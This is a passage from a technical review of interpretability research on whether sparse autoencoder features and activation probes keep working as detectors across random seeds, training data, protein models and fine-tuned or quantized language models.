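$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\;E[h_k^2]}}$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the values of the two features and $E$ is an average over some collection of text. The value is 1 if the features are always proportional and 0 if they are never active together. A further definition compares how the model's output changes when one removes each feature. Two features that respond to different inputs can't score highly on that one either, at least when the output depends linearly on the activations.

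Their model of feature splitting applies to the living-room problem. Suppose that one run learns a feature for living rooms in any language, and another learns a feature with the same decoder direction that has the same values on English text but is zero elsewhere. The decoder cosine is 1, so the English feature counts as reappearing. The agreement in activity is $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is English text's share of the general feature's mean squared value. If English accounts for 99%, the agreement is 0.995, and the features would count as identical under almost any threshold. If English accounts for half, the agreement drops to 0.71. In both cases, only the general feature is active on French text about living rooms.

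Measured agreement between runs therefore depends on the text used to measure it. Suvorikova and colleagues showed this with five SAEs of 64 features each for a tiny story-writing model. They weighted every feature by its mean squared value, then found a way to distribute the weights of one dictionary over the features of another with a low total penalty. Moving weight between two features adds a larger penalty the less their activity agrees. The total penalty measures how much the two dictionaries differ. With the same SAEs, it averaged 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families.

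That 2.6% difference is small, but it held for all 190 pairs of the 20 SAEs trained. It did not generalise to larger models. With ten SAEs for each of three other models, every confidence interval for the difference included zero. Both topics were ordinary English, so these results provide little evidence about what happens when the language changes.

The method also detects partial matches, which a yes-or-no threshold hides. For example, two features from different runs both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On the family stories, 98.75% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight, so the second evidently did something else as well. If either were to be used as a detector, it would matter which one the SAE contained, and a decoder match alone would not reveal the difference.

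### What another random seed leaves unchanged

In the experiments above, the runs differed only in their starting weights. The text, its order and the training objective were the same. If the training text is mostly English, training does little in any run to make a feature respond to French. The sparsity pressure that causes absorption is also present in every run. In the toy absorption experiment described at the start, a decoder comparison would give the general feature a perfect score, even though its encoder missed some inputs.

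Repeating the search in a second SAE, and keeping a feature only if its counterpart also scores well, should still remove some features that fit the source labels only through luck or a quirk of one dictionary. It won't remove a question-mark feature if question marks separate the classes in the source data, since the second SAE may well have that feature too.

Gerasimov and colleagues come closest to measuring how a feature's stability affects its usefulness as a detector. They pooled features from many runs, removed duplicates, built a new SAE from the features that recurred most, and trained it briefly further. On SAEBench, its one-feature probes reached 0.673 accuracy, compared with 0.656 for a standard SAE. This gain is about half the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for a reliable difference on a similar five-dataset benchmark. The SHIFT-based score, which measures how well a spurious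 cue can be removed, fell from 0.269 to 0.258. Neither change is convincing, and the probes were tested on familiar data.

None of the studies in this section reports a correlation between a feature's reappearance and its AUC on shifted data. Testing for one would require several SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, and a concept labelled in two domains. The test would also have to compare features with similar source AUCs.

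### Retraining on different text

A more relevant version of the criterion changes the training text as well. If an SAE trained on legal documents and another trained on chat logs both contain a feature, that is at least some evidence that it isn't peculiar to one kind of text. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory of when this should happen. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of elementary features, or atoms, a few at a time. An SAE with room for $m$ features should then recover the most common atoms in its training data. More exactly, under some regularity conditions, a dictionary close enough to the optimum recovers atom $i$ whenever

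$$p_i \;\ge\; C\,T(m)$$

Here $p_i$ is the fraction of inputs that contain atom $i$, $T(m)$ is the sum of $p_i$ over all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant independent of $m$. Two SAEs trained on different data should therefore share the atoms that occur often in both datasets.

The test used two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, and SAEs with 16,384 features. The training sets included one built from Wikipedia, one without it, and two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the decoder directions in one SAE had a match in another at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. For principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, the median share with a match was 1% and the maximum was 15%. As predicted, features that were common in both datasets were more likely to match.

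This would only partly explain why frequent features are more likely to reappear, since frequency alone was a weak predictor in Lim and colleagues' experiments. It also suggests that someone with plenty of unlabelled target text could test candidate features by training a second SAE on that text and checking which ones reappear. Unlike retraining with a new seed, this uses information about the target data.

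Even so, a match in the new SAE would show only that the direction is in use on target text. The original feature's encoder might still fail to respond there. Features with matching directions can differ in activity even on familiar data, as Peng and colleagues found when they compared SAEs of different sizes. For one of the two models, 72.6% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, but only 59.7% of the features did when the researchers compared activity instead, so at least one feature in eight kept its direction but not its pattern of activity. Running both SAEs on the target text and comparing when their features are active would be a better way to predict transfer. Peng and colleagues did not measure whether the shared features are better detectors of anything outside the training data.

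The training text also affects how closely SAEs trained with different seeds agree. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that text unfamiliar to the model makes its SAEs less reproducible. For each model, they trained two SAEs with different seeds on text the model had generated from an empty prompt, and another pair on each of the other texts. They then measured how much the two SAEs in each pair overlapped. For Pythia 2.8B, which has had no instruction tuning, the overlap was 29% with self-generated text, 22% with two collections of instructions and 13% with a third, FLAN. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, it was 61% with FLAN and 71% with the others.

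Ordinary web text was an exception to this pattern. On four of the five other models, both web collections that Cho and colleagues tested gave more overlap than self-generated text. For example, overlap for Llama 3.2 3B was 22% with either web collection and 18% with self-generated text. Cho and colleagues think that the web collections are familiar and diverse enough to do no harm, and that their self-generated samples covered too little of what the models can produce.

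The SAEs trained on self-generated text had lower overlap, yet they gave the most accurate classification probes in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task. If reproducible dictionaries made better detectors, we would expect the opposite. The evidence is indirect, because the probes used the SAE's whole reconstruction instead of single features, and the tests did not involve a shift between domains. It does show that a training choice can make features less likely to reappear while improving classification.

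### A simpler filter in a protein model

The most direct comparison between reappearance and a criterion that takes less compute comes from biology. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structure, to find which SAE features were worth examining with a language model. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and those of its counterparts in two other training runs.

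In a test of interpretability, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was shown four stretches of protein on which a feature was active and one on which it was not, and asked to pick the odd one out. A feature passed if the model was right at least half the time. Of 141 rarely active features, 17 passed. Stability scores were at least 0.5 for 17 of the 141, and nine of those passed. The pass rate was 53% for stable features and 6.5% for the rest, so filtering by stability saved a good deal of work.

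A simpler score, residue precision, did better than stability. It is the share of a feature's active positions that hold its most common amino acid, and computing it requires only one SAE. Ranking features by residue precision gave an average precision of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for stability. (Average precision is high when the features that pass are near the top of the list.) A threshold of 0.5 on residue precision selected 25 features, including 14 of the 17 that passed.

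Jedryszek and Crook warn that this may reflect the test more than the features. The language model seems to have relied mostly on which amino acids were highlighted, and a simple rule that used only this information was slightly more accurate than the model. Jedryszek and Crook also thought of residue precision only after seeing these results, so it still needs to be tested on other features.

Their comparison with known biology is more relevant to choosing a detector. For each of 35 annotated concepts in each of 21 layers, they found the feature with the highest F1 score. Stability correlated with that score at 0.51, mostly because some types of concept are both easier to detect and more reproducible. Features for particular amino acids had an average F1 of 0.84 and recurred in both other runs 56% of the time, compared with 0.21 and 15% for functional annotations. Within a type, the correlation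 was only 0.09 to 0.19. Someone who already knows which concept to detect would therefore get little help from stability, even on familiar data.

The filter also removed some of the most interesting features. One was active on a histidine, an amino acid, in a short sequence typical of enzymes called kinases. It was active in nine of the 23 such sequences in the data, and among histidines it was active on these 114 times as often as expected from its overall rate. Four others were active mainly where a protein binds zinc. All five had stability scores between 0.21 and 0.41. The researchers looked for a shared subspace that might explain the low scores, as in GPT-2, and found no sign of one, though five features are too few to rule one out.

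In GPT-2, the features that failed to recur were mostly for fragments of words, while the stable ones more often depended on how a word was used. The pattern was nearly reversed in the protein model, where features for a single amino acid recurred and many that depended on the surrounding sequence did not. Reappearance is therefore not a reliable sign that a feature is abstract or independent of surface form, the properties one would hope for in a feature that has to work on unfamiliar data.

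## Predicting transfer when the model has been fine-tuned

Training an SAE is expensive, so people often go on using an old one after someone has fine-tuned the model underneath it. A feature chosen on the original model then has to work in a changed model, and usually on new text as well. Let $t_i(M, D)$ be the AUC of feature $i$ when the SAE reads model $M$ on data $D$. If $M_0$ is the original model, $M_1$ the fine-tuned one, $S$ the source data and $T$ the target data, the total change in AUC is

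$$t_i(M_1,T) - t_i(M_0,S) = \underbrace{t_i(M_0,T) - t_i(M_0,S)}_{\text{new data}} + \underbrace{t_i(M_1,T) - t_i(M_0,T)}_{\text{new model}}$$

The data term is transfer in the sense used so far. The model term can be negative for two reasons. Fine-tuning may have moved the concept to a different direction, so the feature's encoder row no longer detects it. Or the model may still use the old direction, but on different inputs.

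### Forecasting which features will change

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the SAE-based Transferability Score (STS), which is meant to predict, before fine-tuning, how much a model's performance will change in a given domain, such as law or engineering. Each domain gets one score, and a higher score predicts a larger change.

To see how fine-tuning changes SAE features, they first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 worked maths problems, and encoded the model's activations before and after with the same SAE. The 100 features that changed most, out of 28,672, accounted for 25% of the total change.

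To find such features in advance, the researchers use the fact that a model given solved examples in its prompt behaves in many ways like a model fine-tuned on them. They put two solved LIMO problems, $C$, in front of a new problem $x$ and compare each feature's value with and without them. The forecast set $D$ contains the 100 features with the largest average squared change:

$$E_x\left[\left(f_j(C, x) - f_j(x)\right)^2\right]$$

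For Qwen, 57 of these 100 features were also among the 100 that changed most in the actual fine-tuning. A random 100 features would include fewer than one of those on average. The same procedure gave a much lower overlap on the raw entries of the activation vector, where fine-tuning spreads its changes more evenly.

The next step relates the forecast features to a domain. The simpler version of the score adds up their average values on questions $x$ from domain $T$:

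$$\text{STS}_{\text{act}}(T) = E_{x \in T}\sum_{j \in D} f_j(x)$$

The other version measures how much these features change when the prompt includes five solved questions from the domain, $C_T$:

$$\text{STS}_{\text{ICL}}(T) = E_{x \in T}\sum_{j \in D}\left(f_j(C_T, x) - f_j(x)\right)^2$$

Both versions use only the original model. The activation version needs only unlabelled questions from the domain, while the other needs a few worked answers.

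### How well the score predicts performance

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on LIMO and measured the change in performance on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each version of the score and the absolute size of the change.

| Model | Features in the SAE | Activation version | Solved-examples version |
|---|---|---|---|
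| Llama 3 8B | 16,384 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28,672 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The baselines did much worse on Qwen. The similarity between a domain's activations and those of the training data correlated at only 0.11 with the change in performance. A probe fitted to the raw activations reached 0.03, and one fitted to all the SAE features reached 0.08. Comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning gave 0.61, which is still below the score's 0.79, and it requires the fine-tuned model. Picking out the features that will change therefore seems to matter considerably. The score also worked with other training data, with correlations of 0.77 for code and 0.71 for conversations about health.

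These correlations were calculated on very few domains. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, but Zhang and colleagues used "four MMLU-Pro domains with the largest and smallest performance shifts", which could mean four in total or four from each end. A score with no predictive value would produce a correlation of 0.81 or stronger, in either direction, about one time in five with four domains and less than one time in fifty with eight. But choosing the domains with the most extreme shifts tends to strengthen a real correlation, and those domains can't be identified before fine-tuning.

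The selection also leaves out mathematics, whose change was not among the largest or smallest in any of the three models. This is unfortunate because mathematics is a hard case for the score. Most of the forecast features concern maths, so its score should be high, but performance on it changed by only 0.9% in Llama 3 and 1.4% in Gemma 2.

Engineering is an outlier in the other direction. It fell by 9% to 12%, more than any other subject in all three models. Across all 14 subjects, a score of 1 for engineering and 0 for everything else would correlate at 0.82 with the changes in Llama 3 and 0.92 with those in Gemma 2. Choosing that score requires knowing the results, but it shows that a high correlation here is weak evidence about the order of the other subjects. A rank correlation over all 14 would be more convincing.

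The score predicts the size of a change but not whether it will be a gain or a loss. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because nearly every subject got worse after training on LIMO. In a setting with both gains and losses, a high score would be much harder to act on.

The method does not yet extend to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers instead of showing it correct ones. When the researchers trained Qwen this way on maths problems, the score correlated only weakly with the changes in performance, and the forecast features overlapped less with those that actually changed. The correlation became strong again when they replaced the forecast features with the ones that had actually changed. But those are known only after training, so a score based on them can't inform the decision to train, though it can save someone from testing the new model on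 every domain.

### From a score for a domain to a ranking of features

A high STS for medicine would mean that the model may answer medical questions differently after fine-tuning, but not that a feature for drug names, for example, will stop detecting them. A model can get much worse at a subject while its features for that subject remain accurate, and a feature can fail without visibly affecting exam scores.

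Ranking features by their individual terms in the score's sum would work poorly, because every feature outside the forecast 100 would be tied at zero. Keeping the forecast change for every feature would avoid these ties, but it would still measure the size of a change and not the harm it does.

Two recent definitions of a feature's drift do not capture whether fine-tuning changes how well the feature separates positive from negative examples. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines drift as the change in the feature's mean value over training, and *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines it as the average absolute change in the feature's value on each input. Suppose a feature averages 4 on positive examples and 1 on negative ones, in equal numbers. If fine-tuning adds 2 to every value, both measures equal 2, but the AUC is unchanged. If fine-tuning instead lowers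 every positive by 3 and raises every negative by 3, the feature now averages 1 on positives and 4 on negatives, but the change in the mean is 0 and the average absolute change is 3.

Forecasting which features fine-tuning will harm requires labels, and the source labels might be enough. One could run the labelled source examples with and without solved problems from the fine-tuning data in the prompt, and record how much each candidate's AUC falls. To test this prediction, someone would have to fine-tune the model, measure each candidate's AUC on labelled target data before and after, and compare the ranking of those changes with the ranking from the prompt test. The candidates should all be features for the same concept with similar source AUCs. Zhang and colleagues' 57% overlap gives some reason to try this, but their forecast missed 43 of the 100 features that changed most.

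The closest thing to such a test uses dense probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four concepts on two chat models, froze the probes, and scored them again after the models had changed. Some changes were quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Others were LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition $BA$. For a 768 by 768 matrix, with $B$ and $A$ of rank 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

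Quantization hardly affected the probes, with a median loss in AUC of 0.002 to 0.006. After LoRA fine-tuning, the median loss was 0.037, and 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning.

Duan then predicted the losses from information available before the update, including the type of update, the concept, and the probe's statistics on the original model. In three of four tests on held-out groups, the predictions beat the best baseline built from group averages. When the held-out group was a type of update, the predictions' rank correlation was 0.136 higher than the baseline's.

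This shows that the decline of individual detectors is partly predictable, but some of the signal comes from differences between concepts. Across all updates, the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the probes that separated harmful requests from innocent ones with similar wording. Such differences don't help someone choose among ten features for one concept before a single planned fine-tuning run.

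### Whether the old features still apply

All of this assumes that the original SAE still applies to the fine-tuned model. The usual evidence is that it still reconstructs the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarises 2024 results from Kissane and colleagues, who replaced the activations of a chat version of Mistral-7B with an SAE's reconstructions. An SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. For the first version of Gemma 2B, however, the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

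*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The base SAEs have 65,536 features, of which 100 are active on each token. The share of variance that the reconstruction missed rose by about 5% when the text changed from ordinary to chat and the model stayed the same. Switching to the chat model then added another 2% to 3%, so the change of text hurt reconstruction more than the change of model did.

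Kissane and colleagues had attributed this kind of success to similarity, since an SAE should work on a chat model whose activations are nearly the same as the base model's. Galichin and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete. They ran both models on identical text and kept only the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of the tokens, depending on the layer. On them, the researchers compared the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

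$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}$$

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE captured something about the chat model that the base activation lacked. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in at least one, was 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, only 18 to 67 of them would be shared.

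Galichin and colleagues conclude that a base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning but become active on different inputs, a change they call *feature drift*. In a case study of refusal, they found base-model features that, in the chat model, became active on harmful instructions and could be used to control its refusals.

The evidence rules out similarity as the only reason for the SAE's success, but it could still be the main one, because at least 83% of the tokens had a cosine of 0.9 or more. An error ratio below 1 is also fairly easy to achieve on tokens selected for a large distance between the models. For example, if two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.5, a ratio of 0.3 means the error is still 30% of the vector's squared length.

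The low overlap in active features could also have another explanation. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that the active features can change a lot even when the activation vectors barely do. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks and measured the cosine similarity between the raw activations before and after fine-tuning, then did the same for the feature values of an SAE with 262,144 features.

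| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, SAE | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Part of the difference may come from how the raw cosine works. Activation vectors often share a large component regardless of the input. If that component makes up 92% of each vector's squared length, the overall cosine is 0.96 even when the remaining parts have a cosine of only 0.5. Thresholds may add to the effect, because a tiny change can turn off a feature that is just above its threshold. So some of what looks like drift could be features crossing their thresholds, with no change in what they respond to. A detector that reads the encoder output before the threshold is applied would largely avoid this problem.

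*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on a general Gemma model explained 99.7% of the variance in its medical version, on both medical and general text. Individual features can still fail even when the overall score is that high, as Gupte and colleagues warned.

### An image model adapted to new domains

*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, changes the model and the data together. It compares three configurations:

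- the original CLIP with a generic SAE trained on its activations;
- CLIP adapted with LoRA, with the same generic SAE;
- the adapted CLIP with an SAE trained on its own activations for the new domain.

The generic SAE became less reliable on the adapted model as the images became less similar to those in ImageNet. Reconstruction error grew, and classification from the reconstructed activations became less accurate. Sparsity and the use of the dictionary's features also worsened, and the features became less selective for particular classes. Training a new SAE on the adapted model reversed much of this decline.

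The recovery shows that the adapted model's activations still have a good sparse description. But the retrained SAE was matched to both the new weights and the new images, so the recovery doesn't show which of them made the generic SAE fail. A fourth configuration, with the original CLIP and an SAE trained on the new domain's images, would help separate these causes. In the chat models, the change of text mattered more than the change of weights. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied CLIP adapted with learned prompts and found that the activity of its features changed only slightly, and that concepts already present in the original model explained most of the gains.

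The LoRA study also proposes the Domain-Aware Monosemanticity Score, a new measure of how specific a feature is. The usual scores are based on the images that activate a feature most, which can all show dogs even if the feature is now weakly active on half the dataset. The new score penalises such broad activity. Checking a feature by looking at its top examples could likewise miss the false positives that the new domain has introduced.

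### Warnings that need no labels

Only some of the study's measures could warn somebody who has no labels for the new domain.

| Measure | Needs target labels | Separate value for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reconstruction | Yes | No |
| Reconstruction error | No | No |
| Number of active features | No | No |
| How often each feature is active | No | Yes |
| Class selectivity | Yes | Yes |

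Reconstruction error is probably the best general warning sign. A sharp rise is a good reason to distrust the whole dictionary until someone has tested it, but a low error is only mildly reassuring. The number of active features could be a second warning sign, except in a TopK SAE. When there are no labels for measuring accuracy after reconstruction, a substitute is how often the model's prediction changes when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

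How often each feature is active is the only measure in the table that needs no labels and can tell features apart. Like activity overlap on a fixed model, it can't show whether the feature is active on the right inputs. Fine-tuning allows a better comparison, because both models can process the same unlabelled target inputs and one can check whether a feature ranks them in the same order. If the order is identical, the feature's AUC on the target data is the same in both models, whatever the labels are, and the model term in the equation is zero. A low rank correlation is a warning, but the order may have changed only within each class, which wouldn't affect the AUC. None of the studies above reports this correlation for individual features.

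Even perfect agreement between the models gives no information about the data term. The English living-room feature would not activate on the French phrase in either model.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's geometry with little loss in probe performance. Tsatsos trained dense probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models derived from those base models. The direction separating harmful from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in the probes' AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those used in training and from −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

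This result agrees with Duan's where the two studies overlap, although Duan found losses after much lighter fine-tuning. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a collection in which safe prompts contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. Duan's most stable probes used the same collection and had a median loss of only 0.005. How well a detector keeps working after fine-tuning may therefore depend more on its concept and data than on how far the activations have moved.

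The most direct check is to run the labelled source data through the fine-tuned model and recompute each candidate's AUC, which requires no new labels. When Duan's probes failed this kind of test, probes retrained on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the relevant information was usually still there. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any labels, repaired all 111 failed probes on which Duan tried it. The same realignment might make an SAE's encoder work again, but Duan tested it only on dense probes.
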